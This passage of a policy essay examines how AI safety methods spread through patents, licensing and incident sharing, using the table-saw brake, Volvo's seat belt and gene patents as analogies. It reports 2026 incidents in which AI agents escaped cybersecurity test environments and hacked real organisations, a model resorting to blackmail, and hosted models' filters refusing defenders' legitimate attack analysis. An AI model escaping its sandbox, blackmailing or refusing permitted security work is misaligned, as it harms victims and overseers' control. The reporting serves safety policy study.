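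One example can't show how AI patents compare with AI papers in general. OpenAI's moderation paper is unusually practical, and many papers from frontier developers reveal much less. Some patents also reveal more than this one appears to. The speech recognition patent covers OpenAI's Whisper and gives details such as the roughly 680,000 hours of audio used to train it, though OpenAI had already described Whisper in a paper and released its weights.

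### How to test whether AI patents teach

Legal scholars have argued for years that patent disclosure rules work poorly for machine learning. Tabrez Ebrahim, for example, proposed stronger rules in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure* (2020). But nobody seems to have measured how often a competent engineer can rebuild a machine learning method from its patent.

Edward Raff tried to reproduce the main results of 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 162 of them, or 64%. A similar study of patents would give a first comparison with Ouellette's 38%, which is based on what readers believed they could do.

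A better experiment would use methods described in both a patent and a paper. Researchers could randomly assign each team the patent, the paper or only a sentence stating the goal, such as "build a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons". Every team would get the same computing power, starting model and time. The researchers would then attack each filter with requests that no team had seen, and record how many got through and how many innocent requests the filter blocked.

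The experiment needs the teams with only a sentence, because good engineers may build a reasonable filter without any instructions. If the teams with the patent did no better, they would have learned nothing from it, even if it looked complete to an examiner. It would also be worth repeating the experiment with a set of labelled examples added to each patent, as a biologist might deposit a sample. If that produced much better filters, patent offices could consider requiring such a deposit for inventions that depend on training data, with exceptions for private messages and for examples that would help someone build a weapon.

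AI agents could make many more attempts than human teams. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, has agents try to replicate machine learning papers and marks their work against detailed requirements agreed with the papers' authors. A model's training data may include a paper on the patented method, in which case its success could be wrongly credited to the patent. The experimenters could avoid this by using patent applications published after the model's training ended, on methods the company had never described elsewhere. Those applications also matter most for safety, because B has no other description of the method to read.

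## Whether exclusive rights slow the adoption of safety methods

A patent on Developer A's classifier can disclose how to build it and still prevent Developer B from using it. Patents are likewise part of the reason most table saws still lack a safety brake, though only part. Evidence from genetics suggests that patents are less of an obstacle for researchers who want to build on a patented discovery.

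### The table-saw brake

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, physicist and amateur woodworker, invented a brake for it. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. The saw then drives a block of aluminium into the blade, which stops and drops below the table. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes the usual demonstration, in which a hot dog replaces the finger and is barely nicked. The brake tends to destroy the blade, and it sometimes goes off when nobody is in danger.

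The injuries it prevents are common. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimates that doctors and hospitals treated about 49,000 people for these injuries in 2017. About 9% of the injuries were amputations. The agency put the total cost at $3.97 billion, most of it for pain and suffering. Emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 of these injuries in nearly every year from 2010 to 2021, even though a voluntary industry standard had introduced better blade guards, which many users remove.

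Gass first tried to license the brake to existing manufacturers. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap (2015), the manufacturers began seeing a prototype in August 2000. Ryobi came closest to signing. Hackaday (2017) reports that in 2002 Ryobi nearly agreed to pay 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8% if the rest of the industry adopted the brake. Ryobi kept stalling, and Gass's company, SawStop, began making its own saws, which have been on sale since 2004.

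The two sides disagree about why the talks failed. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, blames the terms. Its *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* cites an 8% royalty on the retail price and "onerous" conditions unrelated to safety. Gass thought the manufacturers feared lawsuits. At a 2001 meeting of defence lawyers, a lawyer for Black & Decker presented a hypothetical case about the brake. Gass took the main point to be that if the industry adopted the brake, courts might treat any saw without one as defective. The fear was reasonable. In 2010, a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.5 million to a man whose Ryobi saw had no such brake, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

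SawStop later accused the manufacturers of jointly boycotting its technology. A federal appeals court found the claim plausible enough for the case to continue (*SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015, Justia). The same court later ruled that SawStop had sued too late (*SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018, Justia), so the courts never decided whether there had been a boycott.

By then, SawStop was the one refusing licences, according to its competitors. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes Stanley Black & Decker's claim that SawStop turned away Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 because it feared losing sales of its own saws. Stanley had an interest in making this claim, but the motive is believable. Gass wanted as many licensees as possible in 2002, when he had no saws to sell, but once SawStop was a manufacturer, every licence would have helped a competitor.

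Bosch developed its own system, REAXX, which used airbag technology to push the blade below the table without damaging it. In the agency's tests, REAXX cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm into an artificial finger, and SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm. SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which can stop imports that infringe American patents. A judge there found that REAXX infringed two of the four patents in dispute, according to the USITC record, and in January 2017 the commission banned Bosch from importing or selling it. The ban removed a working safety device from the American market. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back. The settlement is secret, and Bosch may have had reasons other than the ban for staying away.

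### The rule that SawStop's patents helped to defeat

Gass and two colleagues petitioned the product safety agency for a mandatory standard in 2003. The agency proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The proposed standard allowed a saw to cut no more than 3.5 mm into an artificial finger moving towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could choose how to meet this limit.

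The agency estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, although higher prices would reduce sales of table saws by 17% to 50%. It had no power to license patents or control prices. It expected most small manufacturers to need a licence, probably from a competitor, and to leave the market if they couldn't get one on acceptable terms.

SawStop's new owner, the German company TTS, did little to ease this worry. Feldman (2023), one of the agency's commissioners, wrote to TTS and quoted its North American chief executive as unwilling to "craft a workable license structure" while doing so looked futile. Feldman asked the company to commit to licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a promise that patent owners often make when an industry standard depends on their technology.

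In February 2024, SawStop instead offered to give one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect. The company described it as a "key" patent in its announcement, reproduced in Industry Today. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents. At a hearing, its chief executive had said that he knew of no others that would hinder competitors. Three months after the offer, SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer with a different safety system, over three of its patents. Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced a bill to delay any rule until five years after the relevant patents expired or became public, according to a release on PublicNow (2024).

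CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) made this formal in September. To revive the rule, the agency would have to start again with a new proposal. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that consumer advocates predicted more amputations. The proposal limited the depth of the cut and did not require any particular technology, so CPSC was wrong when it later claimed, in a list of achievements, to have prevented a monopoly by withdrawing a rule that "would have mandated a single patented" technology. But one company held so many patents that nobody could be sure how many other ways of meeting the limit were legal.

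The patents therefore slowed adoption by keeping Bosch's saw off the market and by giving opponents of the rule a strong argument. They are a weaker explanation for the failure in 2002. An 8% royalty on a $300 saw would be at most $24, while the agency estimated that the brake would add at least $193 to the price of a small saw, before any royalty. Companies selling saws for under $150 might have refused even a free licence. Patents may also have helped bring the brake to market, because Gass would have had little else to offer investors after the manufacturers turned it down.

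Two European companies, Felder and Altendorf, have since introduced systems that react before a hand touches the blade. Felder offers its system on a saw that costs more than $25,000, so designing around the patents has so far done little for people who buy cheap saws.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is the usual example of a company that made the opposite choice. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, which Volvo began fitting in 1959. In the familiar version of the story, Volvo then gave away the patent and saved a million lives.

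Volvo obtained a US patent on Bohlin's three-point seat belt in 1962. By its own account, the company kept the patent but let other carmakers use the design for free. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had patented an earlier three-point belt in the US in 1955, though Bohlin's was easier to put on and held the body better. Volvo's estimate of a million lives saved is for the belt itself, so it doesn't show how many people would have died if other carmakers had needed to pay to use the design.

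Free access alone did not bring the belt into general use. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, but American manufacturers at first often fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, although Bohlin's simpler design was available. In the early 1980s, fewer than one American driver in six wore a belt. Use rose after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984, five years after Volvo's American patent expired.

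Legal requirements probably did more to spread the seat belt than the free licence did. But the licence removed an objection to those requirements, because no carmaker had to pay a competitor to obey the law. SawStop could have removed the same objection to requiring its brake by opening all the patents a competitor needed.

### Patented genes and Celera's database

Both these stories are famous because they are extreme, so we can learn little from them about how often patents block anything. The evidence from genetics is better because economists could compare thousands of genes under different legal arrangements.

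From 1998, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project put its data online for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its database under contract. When Celera published its draft genome in 2001, academics could look up sequences for free if they agreed not to redistribute them, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions did not last long, because the public project kept sequencing the same genes and had made all of them freely available by the end of 2003.

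In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared almost 1,700 genes that were available only from Celera in 2001 with genes that were already public. Because the public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, Williams also compared genes that it had sequenced in the same year, and followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them increased once they left Celera's control. Across these methods, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. Williams measured this by counting papers on what each gene does and checking whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. The gap remained in 2009, years after the restrictions had ended.

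Sampat and Williams (2019) then studied genes that companies had tried to patent. They found that patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with other genes would make patents look beneficial. To address this, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. A gene whose application happens to go to a lenient examiner is more likely to be patented for reasons unrelated to its scientific promise, so any later difference between the genes that went to lenient and strict examiners is probably due to the patents.

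Both methods gave average effects close to zero on scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests, although the second was less precise. In *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation*, Sampat (2018) summarises the result as no strong effect in either direction. Individual cases can differ from the average. Myriad Genetics used its patents to stop other laboratories from testing for inherited breast cancer risk, and it also kept its data on patients' gene variants private.

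Sampat suggests that the results differ because gene patents usually make the sequences public, while Celera's database required formal permission. Biologists could read a patented sequence and start work immediately, and the owner would then have to notice and decide whether a lawsuit was worthwhile. With Celera, biologists had to accept the terms before seeing the data, and some probably chose another gene.

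Other research on biologists fits this explanation. In a survey by Walsh, Cho and Cohen, few academics reported that patents had restricted their work, and most didn't know whether patents covered what they were using. They had more trouble getting physical materials from other laboratories. Murray and Stern found that citations to a scientific paper fell by about 10% after its authors received a patent on the same discovery, and that the fall was largest for physical substances, which a researcher usually has to request from the owner. But when Murray, Stern and a colleague added later years and a second journal, the overall effect on citations became positive.

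### How far the genetics applies to AI

These two studies don't directly compare secrecy with patents. Celera's protection came mostly from contracts, and anyone who accepted its terms could see the sequences, whereas B can't see A's secret classifier at any price that A has offered. Complete secrecy may therefore do more damage than Celera's protection did. The patent study compared granted applications with refused ones, and the patent office had published both. It therefore measures the effect of the exclusive right on knowledge that is already public, not the effect of keeping the genes secret.

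A patent also poses a greater legal risk to a developer than to a biologist. Companies rarely sue university researchers, who have little money and may be future customers, but B is a rich competitor. And the studies measured research that built on a discovery, while B wants to use A's method in a product. A patent might stop B from using the classifier in its model even if B's researchers could in practice study it.

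The evidence from computing is less reassuring. The federal appeals court for patent cases assigns judges at random, and some judges invalidate patents more readily than others. Galasso and Schankerman (2014) used this variation to estimate the effect of invalidation and found that later patents cited an invalidated patent about 50% more often. The increase came from computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments and biotechnology, with no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It was concentrated where a large company had owned the patent and small companies did the later work. Citations are an imperfect measure, but the situation of a small AI developer facing a patent owned by OpenAI or Google is closer to this pattern than to the genetics evidence.

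### Ways to open a patented method

A patent owner can promise not to sue. In 2014, Tesla made this promise to anyone who used its electric car patents "in good faith". It later explained that the promise excluded companies that had asserted their own intellectual property against Tesla or sold imitations of its products. OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively has similar exceptions. It does not protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim, helps others to do so, or engages in activity that harms OpenAI or its users.

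These exceptions could be very wide. The wording doesn't seem to be limited to patent claims, so a company that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose its protection. A competitor that used one of OpenAI's filters to win customers would also harm OpenAI in the ordinary sense of the word. A court might well read the promise more narrowly, but B's lawyers would prefer a written licence. They would also want to know whether the promise binds anyone who later buys the patents. A developer that wants others to use a safety method could remove most of this doubt by listing the patents and offering everyone a free, permanent licence.

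Several owners can also pool their patents and offer users a single licence. In 1917, the American government needed aircraft for the war and pressed manufacturers into pooling patents that had been holding up production. Since 2010, the Medicines Patent Pool has negotiated licences that let other companies make cheap versions of HIV drugs for poorer countries.

A patent pool among competitors can also slow safety work. In 1955, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to avoid competing over the equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting the allegations. If every company gets an invention at the same time, none gains an advantage by inventing it, and all save money if nobody does. Table-saw manufacturers also set up a joint project in 2003 to develop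 an alternative to SawStop's brake and share the rights, according to Midpage's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2018). Frontier developers that pooled their safety patents would need to avoid promises about when each would use the methods.

Some governments can order a licence if an owner refuses to share. In 2012, India allowed the company Natco to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar in return for a 6% royalty. The United States has no such general power, but the government and its contractors can use any patented invention if the government pays compensation. The Clean Air Act also lets a court order a licence when a company can't otherwise meet certain pollution limits, although this power seems to have gone unused. A similar clause in the law behind the table-saw rule would have answered much of the objection about monopoly, and legislators could include one in any law that requires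 a particular level of AI safety.

American courts can produce a similar result by refusing to ban an infringing product. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner who wants a ban must show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation. A judge could decide that the public interest favours letting B keep its filter and pay A a royalty. The trade commission that excluded Bosch's saws does not apply this test, but its power covers only imported goods. An appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that digital transmissions are not goods, so A would probably have to go to an ordinary court.

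Defensive publication avoids the problem by making a method public before anyone can patent it. The SNP Consortium, which ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust founded in 1999, published a large collection of common genetic variations so that nobody could own them. The companies expected to make their money from drugs and wanted the data they all needed to stay free. AI developers might publish safety methods for the same reason if they expect to compete on what their models can do.

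### When an outsider patents a developer's secret method

Keeping a method secret carries its own patent risk. Suppose A has used its classifier secretly since January 2027, and another company independently invents the same classifier and applies for a patent. American law generally favours the first inventor to file. A's secret use probably wouldn't count as prior art against the other company, because the public could not learn the method from it. A could then be infringing a patent on a method it invented first.

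Congress created a defence for this situation in 1999, at first only for business methods, and extended it to most technologies in 2011. To use it, A must have used the method commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the outsider filed its application. If the outsider published the invention first and filed within the following year, A must generally have used the method at least a year before the publication. Internal commercial use is enough, so a filter on A's own servers should qualify.

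If the outsider files in June 2027, A has used the classifier for only five months and has no defence. If the outsider files in March 2028, A can continue, but it must prove its earlier use with clear and convincing evidence, which requires dated records of what its system was doing. The defence covers only A, so it would not help B or anyone A later tried to license the method to. If another company buys A's business, it can rely on the defence only at sites where the method was already in use, which is awkward for a company that moves its models between data centres.

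The defence usually doesn't apply to inventions that belonged to a university when they were made. This gap could matter because universities do a lot of AI safety research. European countries also protect earlier users, and most don't require a full year of use, but the rights are national and differ in detail.

Defensive patents don't help much against an outsider that only collects royalties, because a company without products has nothing to countersue over. The outsider would still have trouble finding out what A runs on its servers. A could remove most of the risk by publishing the method before anyone else files for a patent, so even a secretive developer has some reason to publish.

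### Who would use a patented alignment method

Now suppose A patents a training method that keeps a model's safety training intact when customers train it further on their own data. A publishes the details, says nothing about licensing and sells its own model. The evidence suggests that other organisations would respond differently:

| Organisation | Likely response |
|---|---|
| A large competitor with many AI patents | Use the method, with or without a formal exchange of licences, because A would risk a countersuit |
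| A frontier developer with few patents | Take a licence if the terms are easy, or look for a variation outside the claims |
| A developer that trains its models outside the countries where A has patents | Use the method without a licence |
| A small American developer of open-weight models | Choose an older method, or go without, if its lawyers notice the patent |
| A university laboratory | Study the method and ignore the patent |

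The small open-weight developer is in the worst position. It can't afford a long lawsuit, and it gives A evidence that a hosted competitor would hide, by publishing its weights and often describing its training. The method may also be most important for its model, since anyone can download the weights and train them further. A might never sue such a company, but the possibility could be enough for a cautious lawyer to advise against using the method.

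Whether A offers licences probably depends on how the method affects sales. If customers choose A's model because it stays safe after further training, A is in the same position as SawStop after 2004 and will be reluctant to help competitors. If the method only reduces the risk of a rare catastrophe, customers may hardly notice it, and A would lose little by doing what Volvo did. Exclusive rights are therefore most likely to slow the adoption of methods that customers will pay for. B also has the most reason to want those methods, so it would put more effort into finding an alternative.

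The expiry of SawStop's last important patents will be a partial test of how much exclusive rights slow adoption. If cheap saws with brakes appear soon afterward, the patents were probably the main obstacle; if not, cost and the fear of lawsuits are better explanations.

For AI, researchers could repeat the comparison of lenient and strict examiners, using published patent applications for safety methods and counting how many other developers adopted each method. They would probably need applications from Google and the large Chinese companies to have enough cases. They would also need to know which methods hosted systems use, because a developer that uses a patented method has good reason not to announce it. Auditors could ask each developer in confidence which published safety methods it had considered, which it had rejected, and whether its engineers or its lawyers made the decision.

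## How knowledge of AI failures reaches other developers

Patents contain almost no information about failures. If Developer A discovers that its classifier misses requests written in cipher, Developer B can learn of it only from A, from the press, from someone the failure affected, or by running into the same problem itself. A good test of these routes came in the summer of 2026, when several developers found that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

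### How developers learned of the 2026 incidents

The first public report came from a victim, Hugging Face, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself but did not know whose model was responsible. This was still unknown on 20 July, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

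OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face's report. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains that in late May an internal team had seen agents obtaining forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. They made repairs and let the tests resume, and agents broke into Hugging Face the following weekend. No agreement between companies could have helped at that point, because the right people inside OpenAI had not received the warning.

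OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It informed the public on 30 July.

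The press mostly followed the companies' own statements, as Chan (2026) did for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Meta incident, however, appeared in the press first. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported in The Information that a Meta model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), though accounts differ on whether this happened on 5 or 6 August. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) soon wrote to Meta, questioning its safeguards, its monitoring and its rules for authorising tests with reduced protections. On 5 August, Constantin (2026) reported further cases from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

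Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both occurred in tests run with Irregular, an outside testing company. According to The Next Web (2026), Irregular described Meta's case as the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A supplier that works for several developers can warn all of them at once, if its contracts allow. It would be useful to know whether Irregular told Meta what Anthropic had found, and when.

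Anthropic's experience is good evidence that publication can spread knowledge of incidents quickly. It had held the evidence for about three months and found it within a day of looking. It needed only OpenAI's news that agents in a supposedly closed test had broken into a real company, and that news would not have helped anyone build a better model. But a break-in at a well-known company is unusually hard to ignore. If developer A had announced only that its classifier sometimes missed harmful requests, developer B would probably have learned nothing it didn't already assume.

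Hugging Face also reported in its statement that safety filters had blocked its staff from analysing the attack with leading hosted models, because their requests contained real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Developers reviewing their own logs might have counted the blocked requests as successes and never found this failure. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models.

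Other companies wanted more detail than OpenAI first gave, as Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*. Five days later, Fortune contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its original post, although OpenAI had also contributed to the longer report. OpenAI's full technical report came out in August, along with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI published all this more or less voluntarily, since state reporting laws arguably did not cover the incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

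### What developers tell one another voluntarily

Developers regularly disclose weaknesses in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. Anthropic reported in one that Claude had resorted to blackmail. But developers usually write system cards for models they are about to release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. System cards also can't cover what customers discover after release unless the developer keeps updating them.

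The main confidential channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body mentioned earlier. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

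- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.
- Threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models.
- Dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For example, B could use A's collection of jailbreaks to test its classifier, but not to make its model more attractive to customers. This rule reduces the commercial risk to A, though A would struggle to check whether B had followed it.

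Little is known about how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum share. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and computer security that could serve good or bad purposes. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Outsiders can't check this claim because the Forum didn't say how many reports each company had contributed or what the improvements were.

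OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the agreement more than a year before the summer's incidents. They may have discussed the incidents privately, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. There is no public sign that anyone sent a warning through the Forum before that disclosure, and OpenAI had not yet understood what it needed to warn others about. The Forum doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although it plans to try sharing information with some non-members.

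Developers can also test one another's models for failures. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. The exercise covered only models that were already public, and the companies did not give each other access to their incident records.

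The summer's incidents led to more cooperation. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Better controls might have brought OpenAI's warning signs to the right people in May, but other developers can learn from a company's audit only if someone shares the findings with them.

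### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up a market, so their lawyers tend to be nervous about any private exchange of information. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this nervousness may deter developers from sharing safety information even when the law would allow it.

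Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts automatically condemn certain agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead expects courts to apply the rule of reason to most safety collaborations, including the exchange of incident reports, and probably to allow them. But A can't be certain of this. Federal agencies, state governments and private parties can all sue, and a private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses. In December 2024, the federal agencies also withdrew guidelines that had explained since 2000 how they would assess collaborations between competitors.

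The risk depends on what A and B agree to do. If A only tells B that classifiers like theirs miss requests written in cipher, a court would have little to object to. If A also mentions when its next model will come out and what it will cost, the conversation could help them avoid competing. An agreement that neither will release a model until both have repaired their classifiers would be riskier still, because it restricts output. Felstead sees little danger if each company decides independently whether to pause, so A can warn B without asking for a promise in return.

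For information sharing, Felstead favours an exemption like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Felstead also suggests other remedies:

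- Congress could extend a 1993 law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The law already seems to cover joint safety testing, but it would need an amendment to cover agreed pauses in development.
- The federal agencies could issue new guidelines that include a safe harbour for safety work. This would be quicker than legislation but would not stop private lawsuits.
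- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular arrangement before they begin.

The developers' behaviour suggests that antitrust law is an obstacle they can manage. The Forum's members found a legal structure that satisfied their lawyers, and Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic had asked regulators for clearer guidance in 2024. Claims Journal reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Its chances of passing in 2026 looked slim.

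An exemption may do little if companies have other reasons not to share. The 2015 cybersecurity law also created a government system for exchanging data on threats. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the data they shared had fallen by 93%. Much of the fall in data came from losing one major contributor. The Forum has only six members, so the information shared through it could also fall sharply if one of them lost interest.

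### Myriad's private data and ClinVar

Medicine has a longer record of what happens when one company keeps safety knowledge to itself. Some variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, while others are harmless. A laboratory can easily read a patient's gene, but it may need to see the same variant in many patients and their families to tell whether the variant raises the risk of cancer. If it can't tell, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance", and the patient may have to decide about preventive surgery without knowing her risk.

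Myriad's patents gave it most of the American market for BRCA tests until 2013, so it saw far more variants than anyone else. It contributed to a public database until 2004 and then kept its data private. Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues described the effect in *The next controversy in genetic testing* (2013). Myriad said that about 3% of its tests produced an uncertain result, compared with around 20% at many European laboratories. Different patients and stricter standards may account for part of the gap, but other laboratories lacked evidence that Myriad had and could not check whether its classifications were right.

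In June 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, and competitors began offering BRCA tests almost immediately. They could legally read the genes but lacked the data to interpret many of the variants they found. Myriad, which had held patents on the genes, still had an advantage because it kept its data secret. An AI developer could end up in a similar position if it patented a filter and kept its record of attacks private.

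Around the same time, the US National Institutes of Health launched ClinVar, a free public archive of gene variants. Laboratories submit variants with their interpretations and any supporting evidence. ClinVar displays every interpretation, even when laboratories disagree, and expert panels review some of the variants. Robert Nussbaum, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, got around Myriad's secrecy through a project that asked clinics for the reports Myriad had sent to their patients, removed the names and submitted the results to ClinVar. Myriad could hardly stop this, because it could not sell a test without telling patients the result. But the reports gave only Myriad's conclusions, without most of the family data behind them.

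Sharing also revealed mistakes. Rehm and colleagues reported in *ClinGen* (2015) that about 12,900 variants in ClinVar had interpretations from more than one source, and that the interpretations conflicted for 17% of these variants. According to a 2017 paper by Harrison and colleagues, four laboratories later re-examined 242 of their disagreements, which they might never have discovered without the archive, and resolved 211.

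AI developers' customers and victims could report failures themselves, as Hugging Face did in July and much as Myriad's patients shared their test results. The AI Incident Database already collects public reports of failures, but it has much less information to draw on than ClinVar. Its entry for Muse Spark 1.1, the model reportedly involved in Meta's incident, notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was. An archive with contributions from developers would be more useful, but it couldn't publish everything, because strangers can use a jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. Publishing a gene variant carries no such risk. A variant also means much the same thing in any laboratory, while a jailbreak may work on one developer's model and not on another's.

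### Why car companies keep crash data private

Self-driving car companies have a problem closer to that of AI developers. A record of one company's crashes and near-crashes could help the others avoid similar ones, but the companies rarely share such records. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of these companies who worked with the data every day about why it is rarely shared.

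The interviews revealed two barriers that Sandhaus and colleagues thought earlier research had missed. The first is that the data contain a lot of the company's knowledge about safety and are expensive to prepare. A car records huge amounts of uneventful driving, so somebody has to find the dangerous moments, label what happened and make them usable for engineers. The finished dataset shows which situations the company has learned to worry about, and even teams within one company argued over access.

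The second barrier is that the employees regarded safety knowledge as their company's competitive advantage rather than as public knowledge that everyone should have. This is the same motive as the wish to be known as the only safe developer, and it would remain even if there were no risk of being sued.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that the industry debate which safety knowledge should be public and which may stay private. They also suggest building tools that make the public part easier to share, and compensating companies for the cost of preparing it. A company could then describe a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a bus, without handing over the video or showing how its software recognised the child.

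Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and employees who handle data may not know why executives decided against sharing. But the findings fit OpenAI's moderation paper, which showed that real labelled examples improved filters far more than a clever training method did. A's collection of successful jailbreaks is both a record of its failures and an expensive set of test data. This makes the Forum's report that members exchange such collections more impressive, if they share their best examples and not just ones already circulating online.

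### Designs that protect the person who reports

Software companies have learned to accept reports of flaws from people they might once have sued. Many now promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow coordinated disclosure and don't copy customers' data. Researchers usually set a deadline before they publish a flaw, to give the company a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. A public catalogue gives each flaw its own number, so that users of the affected software can tell whether they have fixed it.

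This system was useful in July, when OpenAI told another company about previously unknown flaws in its software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. It works less well for flaws in AI models, because one jailbreak may affect several developers' models and the person who finds it may not know which. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordinating centre that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect.

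Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

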